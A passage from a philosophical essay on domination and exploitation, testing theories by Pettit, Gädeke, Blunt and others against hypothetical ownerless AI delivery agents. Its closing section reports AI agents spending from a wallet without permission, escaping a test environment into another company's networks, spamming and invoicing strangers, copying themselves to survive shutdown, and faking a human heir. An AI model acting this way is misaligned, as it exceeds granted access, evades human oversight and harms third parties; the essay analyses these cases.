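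The conditions can also hold where nobody has made an agreement. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of them tells him to get out, the rest will back the order. They dominate him even if nobody says a word. In a later book, Lovett calls such a group a latent team, meaning one that has already solved the problem of acting together or is just about to. A latent team can dominate someone without gaining anything. Throwing the man out wouldn't benefit the other customers and might inconvenience them.

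This answer works well for the jogger, but less well for the slave with three masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that he may have good reason to fear them even if they have never thought of acting together, because his defiance could prompt them to start. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will *become* able to interfere. But the kindly master's slave seemed unfree partly because he needed to flatter his master, and the slave with three masters may need to flatter just as much yet count as undominated.

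Pettit's 2026 paper puts the distinction more generally. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will come into being. Only an agent that already exists and has the power to interfere can dominate you. Pettit also drops his earlier assumption that a team has no will of its own. He now counts lifeguards who share plans for the usual emergencies as a collective agent, and they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

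### Equally armed

The slave is weaker than his master, but Pettit's definition of domination requires only that one party can interfere with the other at will. Andreas Schmidt argues that equals can dominate each other, using the example of a Wild West town where everyone is an extremely good shot. Whoever shoots first almost certainly kills, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. The threat of retaliation is no protection, because the victim is dead. Everyone therefore has equal and unchecked power over everyone else's life.

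MacRae (2024), in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that there is no domination in this town. He doesn't claim that Schmidt's view is incoherent, only that it would require much larger changes to the theory than people have realised. MacRae gives three reasons:

- Theorists describe domination as servitude, mastery or a denial of equal status, and none of these descriptions fits a town of equals.
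- Inferior status seems central to what is wrong in the case of the kindly master, so a concept that doesn't require it no longer picks out that wrong.
- It becomes harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable, at least to some degree.

The first reason is persuasive about mastery, since nobody in the town has a master. MacRae also thinks that domination between equals couldn't involve an inability to look others in the eye. That seems too quick, because everyone in the town has good reason to fear everyone else's power to interfere. Pettit wants people's security to be adequate as well as equal, and in the town it is equal but far from adequate. He could say that everyone there fails the eyeball test without saying that anyone is inferior to anyone else.

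The delivery agent can end a courier's livelihood, so this dispute would apply if each courier had a code that could permanently shut the agent down. Schmidt could call this mutual domination, while MacRae would presumably deny it if the two powers were equal. The couriers have no such code in any of the four variants, so the dispute doesn't affect the verdicts.

### Kolodny's alternative

Niko Kolodny argues in a 2023 book, to which Pettit's latest paper replies, that republicans misidentify what is wrong with slavery and caste. He thinks the wrong is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. One person can subordinate another by having power over her, by having more power than she does over third parties, or by receiving more undeserved regard than she does. But as Pettit reads him, the relationship counts as subordination only if it also affects how the people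 in it act or feel. For instance, the stronger party might use or welcome the power, or the weaker party might feel afraid or grateful.

Kolodny also thinks that hierarchy is less bad, or not bad at all, when something tempers it, for example if it is brief, limited to one part of life, or easy to escape.

Pettit's main objection is that, if subordination is the problem, the stronger party's goodwill is enough to solve it. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's view, Torvald would solve the problem by refusing to use this power and regretting that he has it, but Pettit thinks Nora needs a change in the law. He adds that on Kolodny's view weaker parties can even be to blame for their own subordination, since they could undo it by refusing to submit, though this seems to demand a lot of someone in Nora's position.

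Kolodny doesn't require the superior party to gain either, but he is stricter than Pettit about who that party can be. He holds that only a natural person can subordinate someone. He thinks ranking an individual below a company or a state is a kind of category mistake, though he accepts that a person can be subordinate to the officials who make the state's decisions. On this view, the owner in OWNED might subordinate the couriers, if they really deal with one another, but an ownerless agent never could, however intelligent.

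### Who can cut the couriers' shifts

In OWNED, the owner can change the agent's instructions. Through the agent, he can cut a courier's shifts or stop hiring her, and she has no other work to go to. Before complaining to the local newspaper, she has to consider whether he would mind. On Pettit's account, he dominates her, provided he knows about his power. An owner who wrongly believes he shut the agent down years ago doesn't dominate anyone.

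If the owner loses the password to the account, the 10 dollars an hour pile up out of his reach, but he still dominates the couriers because he can still dismiss them. He would also dominate them if he raised their pay to the full 16 dollars. Pettit holds that an offer you can refuse adds an option without changing the others, so offering a low wage isn't interference in itself. If the couriers had strong legal protection against dismissal and cuts to their shifts, they could be largely free of domination while still earning 6 dollars. Their complaint of domination is therefore about having to please the owner, and they need a separate complaint about the wage.

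WASTE and OWNERLESS differ only in where the money goes, so a republican has to reach the same verdict about both. In each case the owner is dead, and the verdict depends on whether the software is the right kind of agent. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He distinguishes plan-makers, which work out what to do in new situations, from plan-takers, which match a limited range of situations to ready-made plans. A delivery agent that reroutes couriers around an unforeseen flood looks like a plan-maker, while a program that picks one of five fixed rotas is at most a plan-taker.

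Meeting this definition may not be enough, since a dominator must also be aware of its power. Simpson reports that Pettit also tests for personal agency by "conversability", roughly whether one can talk to and engage with the agent to mutual benefit. If the software falls short, it is more like the weather than a dominator, and the owner's death ended the domination even though the software still cuts shifts and dismisses people. A republican could say that the couriers have lost options but no longer need anyone's permission. This will seem unconvincing to a courier who is still trying to guess what will get her dismissed.

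In MARKET, none of the delivery agents sets the wage, even if each one is an agent in Pettit's sense. Lovett and Pettit say that consumers who jointly affect prices without coordinating are a "mere multitude", and the delivery agents and their buyers seem to be one too. A multitude has no will, so it can't dominate, although some philosophers think the market itself can. Each agent can still dismiss a courier, but this gives it little power over her, since she can get the same 6 dollars from another.

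Pettit thinks the couriers still have a complaint. When a new technology makes people's skills worthless, he says, there may be no offender, but the state is answerable if it could put things right and doesn't. The couriers could make the same complaint against the state about their wage.

The verdict on MARKET would change if the delivery agents shared a blacklist. If each refused to hire anyone whom another had dismissed, and each knew that the others would do the same, a courier dismissed once would lose her livelihood. If they are the right kind of agents, they would then be a team in Lovett and Pettit's sense and would dominate her, even though competition still kept their profits at zero.

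## Whether social structures can dominate without a dominator

On the republican view, no single agent in MARKET has much power over a courier, because she can always leave for another. But she has to work for one of them, and there is nobody she could persuade to raise the wage. Some philosophers think that a class of owners, the market or the law itself can dominate people in her position. Pettit and Lovett accept that laws and markets often give people the power to dominate, but they hold that only agents dominate. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, calls this the facilitation view.

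### Free to leave any boss

In the nineteenth-century United States, a movement now known as the labour republicans wanted cooperatives to replace wage labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint from their *Journal of United Labor* that the worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends their view in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013). Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

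1. A minority owns the land, machines and other things that people need in order to produce anything.
2. Everyone else still has to live. They can't steal or count on charity, and although some of them may become owners, not all can.
3. So they have no reasonable alternative to working for some owner, even if they can leave any particular one.

Gourevitch thinks that Pettit overlooks this kind of domination because Pettit looks for someone who could knowingly interfere with a specific person. Nobody planned the overall distribution of property, and most owners have never heard of most workers. Gourevitch thinks it is enough that owners intend to defend their ownership of productive assets, since others then foreseeably have to work for one of them. A worker therefore has "many masters". He compares this with Roman slavery, which relied on citizens other than slave-owners to catch runaways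 and be ready to oppose anyone who wanted to end it.

The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative, and Gourevitch says little about this. Bryan turns to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who holds that B is not an acceptable alternative to A if B is both worse than A and particularly bad. The couriers seem to have no acceptable alternative by this test, since their next best option is worth only 4 dollars an hour. The test is harder to apply to someone who could live off her parents for a year.

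Other republicans accept the problem but think that workers can get reasonable alternatives without owning everything collectively. Robert Taylor wants strong competition between employers, which MARKET has, and a capital grant for every citizen, which it lacks. He wants both so that anyone could leave a bad job and start a business. Taylor, Pettit and Lovett all see a competitive market as close to the opposite of domination, because no buyer or seller can impose terms on anyone else.

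Bryan doubts that grants would be enough. Someone who uses the money to start a company may still depend on larger owners for investment or customers. An app developer, for example, needs Apple and Google to host her app, and they set the terms. Bryan concludes that what matters is whether people can make a living without the cooperation or permission of those who control most of the resources. Owning a few tools doesn't guarantee this, since a garment worker who has to bring her own sewing machine to the factory is no more independent for owning it.

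The conference paper *Up Close and Personal* defends the facilitation view against Gourevitch. It accepts that the many masters help cause domination but denies that they dominate anyone themselves. It also questions why Gourevitch counts only owners as masters. A think-tank employee who writes articles praising private property helps sustain the system, and so does a worker who would report a theft from the factory. If supporting the system makes someone a master, many workers are masters too. On the paper's account, each worker has one dominator, the boss, and the distribution of property is bad because it forces people into that relationship.

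The two sides disagree about how to describe Amazon's 2017 search for a second headquarters site. According to Bryan, 238 American cities made pitches, with offers that included tax incentives, renamed streets and an exclusive airport lounge. Amazon had no special power over most of these cities yet, but they were already trying to please it. Bryan sees this as structural domination by those who control investment. *Up Close and Personal* concedes that the case is awkward for its view, since the cities changed their behaviour before any relationship existed. It replies that the cities were inviting a future dominator, so someone who objects only to personal domination still has a reason to object to the contest.

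This reply works if a dominator eventually appears. Suppose that a city gives up its parks to attract investors and none comes. The facilitation view implies that the city was never under anyone's power, even though it tried throughout to win the favor of powerful investors.

### Owners who are bound too

In Gourevitch's account, owners have power over workers. In an interview with Polychroniou, in *Dismantling Domination*, the political theorist William Clare Roberts says that for Marx, owners are not fully in control either. Many radicals of Marx's time saw capitalists as monopolists backed by the government. Marx replied that capitalists depend on the market just as workers do, and that a capitalist who doesn't do what the market requires will lose out to one who does. Everyone's livelihood depends on decisions by many other people that nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this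 "all-round social domination".

The Stanford entry on domination explains why someone might say that a market dominates producers. A slave has to think about what the master wants before thinking about what would be best. A producer likewise has to think about what will sell at a profit, whatever she believes is worth making. She also can't argue with the market. She can bring out a cheaper product, but this only adds to the pressure on everyone else.

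On this view, domination doesn't require a ruler, and people can profit from the market while being subject to it. A factory owner who makes a million dollars a year is under the market's power if he would lose the factory by running it differently. *Impersonal Domination in Marx’s Capital* treats this as only part of Marx's account, and distinguishes domination by the market from the capitalist class's domination of workers.

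If owners really have no choice, it seems to follow that they don't dominate their workers. *Up Close and Personal* finds this argument in the work of Michael Thompson, who imagines a factory owner deciding whether to dismiss everyone and move abroad for cheaper labour. Thompson thinks that the logic of the economy makes the decision, whatever sort of person the owner is. The paper gives two replies:

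- Even if the market dictates every decision that affects profit, it leaves many others open. An owner could harass his workers or put pressure on them about politics at no cost to the business.
- The market rarely dictates even the first kind of decision. A worker who refuses all employment may go hungry, while an owner who refuses to move abroad usually just makes less money.

The second reply fits OWNERLESS but not MARKET. In OWNERLESS the agent could raise the wage from 6 dollars to 10 and still keep 6 dollars an hour, but in MARKET an agent that paid 7 dollars would lose a dollar on every hour of work. The paper uses a test from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who counts an alternative as unacceptable if it would take the chooser's well-being below some threshold. A human owner who closed an unprofitable delivery business might be ruined, or might retire comfortably. The test doesn't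 clearly apply to an AI agent unless the agent has well-being to lose.

The first reply applies to MARKET if changing jobs costs something. Suppose a dismissed courier needs three days to start with another agent. At 6 dollars an hour for an 8-hour day, she loses 144 dollars, which is a lot for someone on her wage. An agent could then treat her quite badly before she left, even though its competitors pay the same. The republican verdict on MARKET assumes that she can switch agents almost for free.

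### Gaolers and prisoners

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis agrees that structures can constrain the powerful, but he doesn't think this puts them in the same position as the people below them. He starts from Jean Renoir's film *The Grand Illusion*, in which French prisoners of war and their German gaolers are mostly decent people caught up in the same war. The gaolers have roles to perform and can't simply open the gates. But they still hold the prisoners, and the war doesn't imprison both sides equally.

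Vrousalis uses another pit example to show what a structure adds. Adam and Eve live alone on an island, Eve falls into a pit, and Adam will help her out only if she does all the housework forever. Adam dominates Eve, but the domination is not structural. Now suppose that a third party, whom Vrousalis calls Regulator, pushes women, and only women, into pits. Adam makes the same demand, but his domination of Eve is now part of a sexist pattern.

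If Regulator did this on a thousand islands, men would have power over women everywhere without ever meeting or making a plan, because Regulator would replace the organisation they would otherwise need. He thinks the state is a plausible regulator of the relationship between owners and workers in a capitalist economy.

The philosopher Anca Gheaus asks in a comment on Vrousalis's post whether the regulator has to be a separate agent. Adam and Eve might both have grown up with the idea that women do the housework, and that norm could have the same effect as someone who digs pits. If norms can be regulators, structural domination needs only one powerful party, but it still needs that one. On Vrousalis's account, a structure surrounds a relationship in which one agent has unjust power over another. Without Adam, Eve would be in a pit but not under anyone's power.

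### The mugger in the park

Gädeke thinks structures are essential to every case of domination, including those that seem to involve only two people. Her example is a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke argues the case creates a dilemma for him. If being able to interfere is enough, the mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination is just a kind of interference, and republicans lose what is distinctive about their theory. Pettit's awareness condition limits domination to the people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke thinks this doesn't explain why noticing someone matters so much.

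Gädeke's solution is to ask where the mugger's power comes from. In a society that protects everyone equally, he depends on luck, because he loses his power if a passer-by turns up or the police are nearby. She calls this an opportunistic capacity and denies that it is domination, although it is dangerous and wrong. In a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women but punishes the mugging of men, the same man with the same gun dominates the women he has noticed in the park, because he would get away with mugging them even if someone called the police. He doesn't dominate the men, although he could shoot them just as easily.

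In the Stanford entry's more striking version, the mugger has just escaped from slavery in the American South and his victim is an elderly slaver. For a few minutes the mugger has the power to kill him. But every law and custom around them supports the slaver, and it would be strange to call the slaver the dominated one.

Gädeke distinguishes two kinds of domination:

- Interpersonal domination is a relationship between identifiable people, one of whom has a robust capacity to interfere with the other. It also involves "peripheral agents", who don't dominate the victim themselves but keep up the norms that make it possible. Neighbours who shrug off a husband's violence are an example.
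- Systemic domination doesn't require any particular dominator. A woman in the sexist society might work at a women's helpdesk, live with other women and avoid relationships with men. No man has power over her at the moment, but she still lives under norms that deny her an equal say about what happened when a man harasses her.

Pettit would say that this woman is only at risk of domination. Gädeke replies that the norms already deny her the standing that domination takes away, even if she never meets a man who uses them.

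Gädeke says that systemic domination is "not agent-less". The system has no power beyond that of the people who act within it, and it persists because countless people repeat the same norms every day. It also needs some people to end up with more power than others. She contrasts this with language. Grammar limits what all of us can say, and no speaker chose it, but it usually doesn't empower some speakers while disempowering others, so it doesn't dominate anyone.

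None of these people has to benefit from the domination. A man in the sexist society dominates the women under his power whether he enjoys his privileges or resents them. But the norms have to put some group in the stronger position.

Gädeke's account gives an awkward result about crime. Suppose a kidnapper in an otherwise just society keeps a woman in a cellar for five years. He decides when she eats and sleeps, and she spends her days trying to keep him in a good mood. If no social norm supports him, his power seems to be opportunistic, so on this account she is not dominated. Gädeke allows that a long kidnapping might be a limiting case, but she would first ask why no neighbour noticed and why the police failed. The answer might be that he was careful, and it is hard to believe that whether he dominated her depends on that.

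### The island without slave-owners

Hasan goes further than Gädeke and holds that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks individuals as such never dominate anyone. He calls Pettit's approach "dyadic" because it treats domination as a relation between two parties, and he thinks it misdescribes even slavery, its standard example.

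An ordinary bully and a slave-owner can both force someone to work, but only the slave-owner can call the police if the victim runs away. According to the Stanford entry, Hasan objects that on the facilitation view this difference is just a detail about where the power comes from, so a tyrant and a bandit are doing essentially the same thing.

Lovett accepts something like this result. In an example that Blunt discusses, a state abolishes slavery but a former owner keeps enough power to hold on to her slaves. Lovett thinks that nothing fundamental has changed for them. Blunt replies that they are in a new relationship, because the law used to make her their owner and she now has to rely entirely on her own power to keep them.

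Lovett's best argument uses another example. On an island with legal slavery, all the slave-owners realise that owning people is wrong and sail away for good, but nobody repeals the law. Lovett says it makes no sense to call the people left behind dominated, since nobody could interfere with them. This is persuasive as long as nobody will ever land on the island. If ships full of slavers pass every month, the islanders have to hide and post lookouts, and the law matters a great deal to them. Pettit and Lovett could say the islanders face a serious risk of domination, while Hasan could say they are already unfree, because they can't escape conditions in which someone may enslave them at any time.

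Blunt tries to settle the dispute by distinguishing the source of domination from its site. The source is whatever gives the dominator power, such as a gun or a law of slavery. The site is where the uncontrolled power operates, which may be a relationship between two agents or the rules themselves. Pettit and Lovett accept that institutions can be sources, and Blunt argues that they can also be sites.

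His main example is an idealised form of apartheid. A white minority writes laws that keep everyone else out of power, good jobs and certain beaches. Independent judges enforce these laws strictly, so nobody in the majority has to fear a policeman's whims. Lovett thinks power is arbitrary only if nothing outside its holder constrains it, and here publicly known, impartially enforced rules constrain everyone. He therefore has to say that this regime is unfair but not dominating. Blunt finds this hard to accept, because the majority had no say in the rules and can't change them.

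Blunt gives a smaller case to show that domination does not require any official to have discretion. A state with an established church bars members of other churches from its best universities. An admissions officer turns down a student from a small independent church, as the law requires, though she may regret it. Blunt calls her an "agent of domination" but not a "dominating agent", because she enforces an arbitrary power without having any herself.

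Someone could object that people still dominate in both cases, since the white minority and the members of the official church made the rules and could change them. Blunt largely agrees. His final definition requires an agent with a capacity to interfere arbitrarily, and in cases of systemic domination this means those who shaped the rules. But he also imagines a case without such agents, in which a lawgiver from outside imposes apartheid and then dies. Automatons enforce the rules, nobody can reprogram them, and even the privileged group has no influence over its own position. Blunt says this is "at least possible" as a case of pure systemic domination.

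The example doesn't fit Blunt's own definition, though. The privileged group has no power to change anything, the automatons have no will, and the lawgiver is dead, so no agent has the capacity the definition requires. Blunt has to drop either the requirement or the example. He wrote in 2015 that such a case was too remote to be a pressing issue.

### When everything dominates

Republicans worry that structural domination is too easy to find. Traffic rules, house prices and fashions all limit what people can do, and no individual controls any of them. If all of these dominate us, saying that a law dominates someone tells us very little. The Stanford entry calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

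This objection applies most strongly to Roberts's Marx, because nearly everyone in a modern economy depends on buyers who might go elsewhere, including bakers, surgeons and bankers. Roberts could reply that a common condition can still be a bad one, and that people made markets and could change them, unlike the weather. Complaining is pointless only if the condition is unavoidable. But Roberts also says that we do not yet know how to replace capitalism with something better. That doesn't refute the complaint, but it leaves unclear what the person complaining is asking for.

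Gädeke has a better defence, because she counts a structure as dominating only if it empowers some people and disempowers others, which includes patriarchy but excludes grammar. This restriction also lets her raise the same objection against Pettit. If domination depends only on who could interfere with whom, a very strong man may dominate everyone on his street, and a nurse may dominate a patient she could push down the stairs. Pettit can answer that the law deters such interference, but Gädeke thinks he is then relying on structures after all.

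However, a drawback of this restriction is that she can't call a structure domination if it makes everybody's life worse and puts nobody in a stronger position, no matter how little say people have in it.

Blunt replies that domination comes in degrees. The chance of a robbery doesn't stop people from planning their lives, but a slave can't plan anything without the master's permission. He therefore thinks republicans should try to minimise domination and not expect to eliminate it. This helps with trivial cases, but it leaves open whether a severe hardship with no dominator, such as a lifetime on 6 dollars an hour, is severe domination or something else.

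### Who has to have power, and who has to gain

| Account | What dominates | Does anyone have to be in the stronger position? | Does anyone have to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation view (Pettit, Lovett) | An agent or an organised group | Yes, the dominator | No |
| Gourevitch | The owners of productive assets | Yes, though they need not know the worker | No, though owners usually do |
| Roberts's Marx | The market | No, it binds owners too | No |
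| Vrousalis | A powerful party, with a regulator behind it | Yes | No, unless it is also exploitation |
| Gädeke, on systemic domination | Norms that many people keep up | Yes, some group | No |
| Hasan | Institutions such as slavery or labour law | Not an individual dominator, but people must have unequal standing | No |
| Blunt | An agent, or those who shaped the rules | Yes by his definition, perhaps not in the automaton case | No |

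None of these accounts requires anyone to gain from domination, so under all of them it doesn't matter whether the 10 dollars an hour goes to an owner, to computing or into a locked account. Gourevitch comes closest to requiring a gain, because people usually defend their property for what it brings them. But an owner who defended private property on principle and lost money every year would still be one of the many masters.

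The accounts differ much more about the stronger position. If domination requires someone to occupy it, a structure that contains only weak people and machines may not dominate anyone.

### OWNERLESS and MARKET

For Hasan, the owner's death in OWNERLESS should change very little. The couriers live under the same labour law as in OWNED, and if that law dominated them before, it still does. Gourevitch could say something similar, provided that the couriers still have many other masters, namely people in the region who own productive assets and defend a system of property that leaves the couriers with no other way to live.

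Blunt's automatons are the closest precedent for OWNERLESS. In both cases a person set up an arrangement and died, machines carry it on, and the people under it can't change it. But the automatons apply fixed rules, while the delivery agent decides from day to day who works. If the agent has a will of its own, this is ordinary domination between two agents. If it doesn't, the couriers' situation may be an instance of Blunt's pure systemic case. Blunt could therefore count OWNERLESS as domination either way, though only tentatively if the agent has no will.

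Gädeke's account is harder to apply. The agent's power to cut shifts rests on contract law, the shortage of jobs and officials who let a dead man's business keep running, whereas the mugger's power is a matter of luck. Those officials look very much like her peripheral agents. But she treats status and domination as social practices between humans, and she sets aside a deity or an alien that could overpower people without any social support. The delivery agent does need that support, unlike the alien, but it isn't a human with a higher status than the couriers. She could call OWNERLESS systemic domination if the town's norms rank the couriers below other people, for instance if its courts hear every claim except a courier's appeal against dismissal.

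Roberts and Gädeke disagree outright about MARKET. Marx, as Roberts reads him, should say that the market dominates the couriers. Their living depends on thousands of pricing decisions that they can't predict or influence. The same is true of the delivery agents, which have to pay 6 dollars or shut down. If Pettit is right that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, the agents' predicament neither strengthens nor weakens the couriers' complaint.

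Gädeke would ask whom the market empowers. The delivery agents can't set the wage, and the buyers are AI agents too, with no standing among people. So on her account, MARKET is systemic domination only if the same norms also put some group of humans above the couriers. It would qualify in a town where doctors and landlords decide the labour laws and couriers can't vote, but not in a town where every human is a courier.

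The best reason for calling both cases domination is that the couriers' lives can stay the same when the human disappears. Suppose the owner in OWNED dies one night. The next day a courier still checks her phone for shifts, still takes the late run in case refusing it counts against her, and still has nobody to appeal to. It would be odd to tell her that she became free overnight. Her situation is also unlike a flood, because human rules keep her there and the town could change them.

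The best reason to deny that social structures can dominate without a dominator is that domination is supposed to be a distinct complaint about needing someone else's permission to live as one does. People who are poor, unlucky or badly paid also have serious complaints, but we learn less about what is wrong with their lives if we call all of these domination. Lovett and Pettit can add that the couriers in MARKET have nobody to please, since flattery doesn't change prices.

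Adding a minimum wage to both cases shows how much weight each reason has. If the town required every employer to pay 10 dollars an hour, the couriers in OWNERLESS would be better paid but would still have to keep the agent satisfied. In MARKET, every agent would have to charge at least 10 dollars, and the buyers would probably pay, since the work is worth 16 dollars to them. If the couriers could still change agents easily, it is hard to see what complaint of domination would remain. Roberts could reply that the buyers might switch to drones next month without giving the couriers a say, but a baker has no say either when customers start buying their bread at a supermarket.

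## AI agents that serve no human, and the people who may still gain

AI agents already hold money, run shops and choose whom to hire. Most resemble the agent in OWNED, because a company pays for them and can switch them off. A few come closer to OWNERLESS, although people often turn out to be directing or profiting from them.

### Agents with a company behind them

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It offered some applicants work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes, and it didn't always tell them it was an AI.

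Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but the first dismissal at Andon Market suggests that people at the lab do make some decisions. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. The lab is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so if anyone dominates them, it is probably the lab. The shop hasn't made a profit, but the lab may still benefit from it because its business is finding out how agents fail.

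Skyfall AI's agent Steve-001 is a more ordinary commercial case. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, the agent runs three businesses that the company bought. Monthly revenue has grown by 127.7 percent at one, while revenue at another is still 3 percent below its level at purchase. If Steve-001 underpaid someone, Skyfall would presumably keep the savings.

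An owner can also tell an agent to make money and end up with less. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven AI models each got 300 dollars, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. One sent strangers 50 invoices, worth 12,350 dollars, for work they hadn't asked for. Another sent job seekers so much spam that one recipient started a public thread about it. The lab stopped both runs and voided the invoices once it noticed. The agents earned nothing from customers and spent about 360 dollars on purchases, plus 2,800 on the computing that ran the models.

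The experiment is more like the case of the burnt warehouse, whose owner planned to profit but failed, than like WASTE. As in WASTE, the strangers' trouble made no money for the lab, but the lab would have received the money if anyone had paid.

An agent can act in ways its owner never wanted and still have an owner. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that OpenAI asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. After failing to get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, though they had little real value. In a more serious incident, discussed in Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, agents got out of an OpenAI test environment and into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's knowledge or approval. They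 were still running on OpenAI's computers, though, and somebody could have shut them down.

### Agents that are hard to switch off

Some developers run agents on blockchains, shared records that many independent computers maintain so that no single operator can change them. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes two examples. Truth Terminal, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a cryptocurrency whose value peaked at $1 billion. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue their own tokens to support themselves and can create new agents. Hu and Rong say even the person who deploys one of these agents can't shut it down alone.

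People still influence Spore.fun, even though its agents seem to have no owners. Holders of a parent agent's tokens vote on the characteristics and purpose of its child agents, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). They can presumably also sell the tokens at a profit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues more generally that a wallet lets an agent pay for things without human approval, but whoever runs its model or servers may still be able to turn it off. A human also set up the accounts and provided a prepaid card for a company that an AI operates, according to the company's website, Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*.

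Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what full independence would require. A self-sovereign agent works without supervision, pays its own way, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself between computers. Two of these abilities come with a simple threshold:

- The agent pays its own way if its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including computing, tools, payment fees and failed attempts.
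- It survives attempts to shut it down if it makes copies faster than others can remove them. If hosts close five copies a day and the agent starts six, some copies keep running.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought no agent yet met the full definition, partly because agents made too many mistakes on long projects. Models have since improved considerably, and according to Hyperdimensional, the best ones may already have the necessary abilities.

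OWNERLESS requires much less than this. The delivery agent only has to cover its costs and avoid attention. Qu and colleagues mention one AI model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, the 10 dollars the agent keeps from one hour of a courier's work would pay to run the agent for about 10 hours. The company that hosts it could switch it off, but has little reason to while the agent pays its bills.

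*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers how an agent might lose its owner. The owner could die or lose the keys that control the agent, or the owner could be an online organisation whose members gradually stop taking part. The blockchain would not record the change. The agent would stop only when it ran out of money, and anyone could restart it by sending more.

Hu and Fangting explore this in a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the last stage of their story, an agent gets around the rule by hiring people to pass identity checks for it and registering an invented human as its heir. Its paperwork would look convincing to someone searching for the hidden human behind it, even though there isn't one.

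In many countries, the property of someone who dies without heirs goes to the state, so the government might legally own the agent in OWNERLESS and the money it takes in. But if no official knows about the agent, nobody directs it or receives its money, and the couriers are in the same position as if it had no owner.

### Companies with no members

An ownerless agent could sign contracts and hold property more easily through a company. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law may already allow a limited liability company to operate with no human members. His method has roughly three steps:

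1. A person sets up a company and is its only member.
2. The company adopts an operating agreement under which it must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving the company with assets, software and no members.

The main legal obstacle is that many statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule in some states. Critics doubt that courts would accept that reading, since legislators presumably never meant to create companies without people. Two companies that own each other might avoid the problem, because each would have a member. Bayern's argument is about what the law permits and doesn't show that an AI agent runs such a company today.

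A company with no members could still benefit a person. The founder might withdraw as a member but keep a contract to sell it software at a high price. To find out who gains, we would have to look at what the company pays for as well as who owns it.

### Who gets the 10 dollars

The agent in OWNERLESS spends $10 on computing for every hour a courier works, and that money goes to whoever sells the computing. Similarly, in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the agents earned nothing, but their suppliers received about $2,800.

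Suppose the computing company's costs are 8 dollars for every 10 it charges, so it makes 2 dollars from each hour of courier work. If the agent paid the couriers 10 dollars an hour, as an even split requires, it would have only 6 dollars left for computing, and the company would make 1.20 dollars. So 80 cents an hour of the company's profit comes from the low wage. But this assumes that its machines would otherwise stand idle. If another customer would have rented them at the same price, the company gains nothing from the couriers' low pay.

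If the machines would have been idle, the computing company benefits. But like Malmqvist and Szigeti's fortunate son, who didn't know where his money came from, it doesn't seem to exploit anyone. The 80 cents matters only if exploitation requires that someone gain, no matter who. It is hard to believe that view, because it implies that the agent could exploit the couriers when the data centre has spare machines but not when it is full.

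The company's role would be more serious if it knew about the wages and encouraged them, for example by offering the agent a discount for spending more. Whether the person who gains had any part in setting the terms matters more than the size of the gain, because a landlord who cheats a tenant out of one dollar still takes advantage of her.

Other people could gain too. The developer of the agent's AI model may charge for each use, and the developer's shareholders may receive part of that revenue. Customers gain if a delivery is worth more to them than its price. They can also gain from an agent's mistakes, as when Claudius, an agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, sold employees tungsten cubes at a loss.

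Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the money when an agent makes copies of itself:

- Each copy keeps its own earnings, as in OWNERLESS.
- All the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can take money out, as in OWNED.
- Each copy has a wallet of its own but pays part of its surplus to the developer once its balance passes a threshold.

They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. If so, the first agents that seem to have no owner will probably be sending money to someone.

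Even WASTE may have beneficiaries if we count every gain. A bank can lend out the money in the locked account. If the money is a cryptocurrency with a fixed supply, locking some of it away may make everyone else's coins slightly more valuable. But the same people would gain in the same way if a millionaire forgot the password to an account, so we can't infer from their gains how anyone treated the couriers.

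Gains like these are also hard to remove from MARKET. The AI buyers save 10 dollars an hour, but they also need computing and electricity. As long as people own the data centres and power stations, some of the savings will probably reach them. For no human to gain, the machines would have to own their suppliers or never spend the money.

### People who dominate through AI

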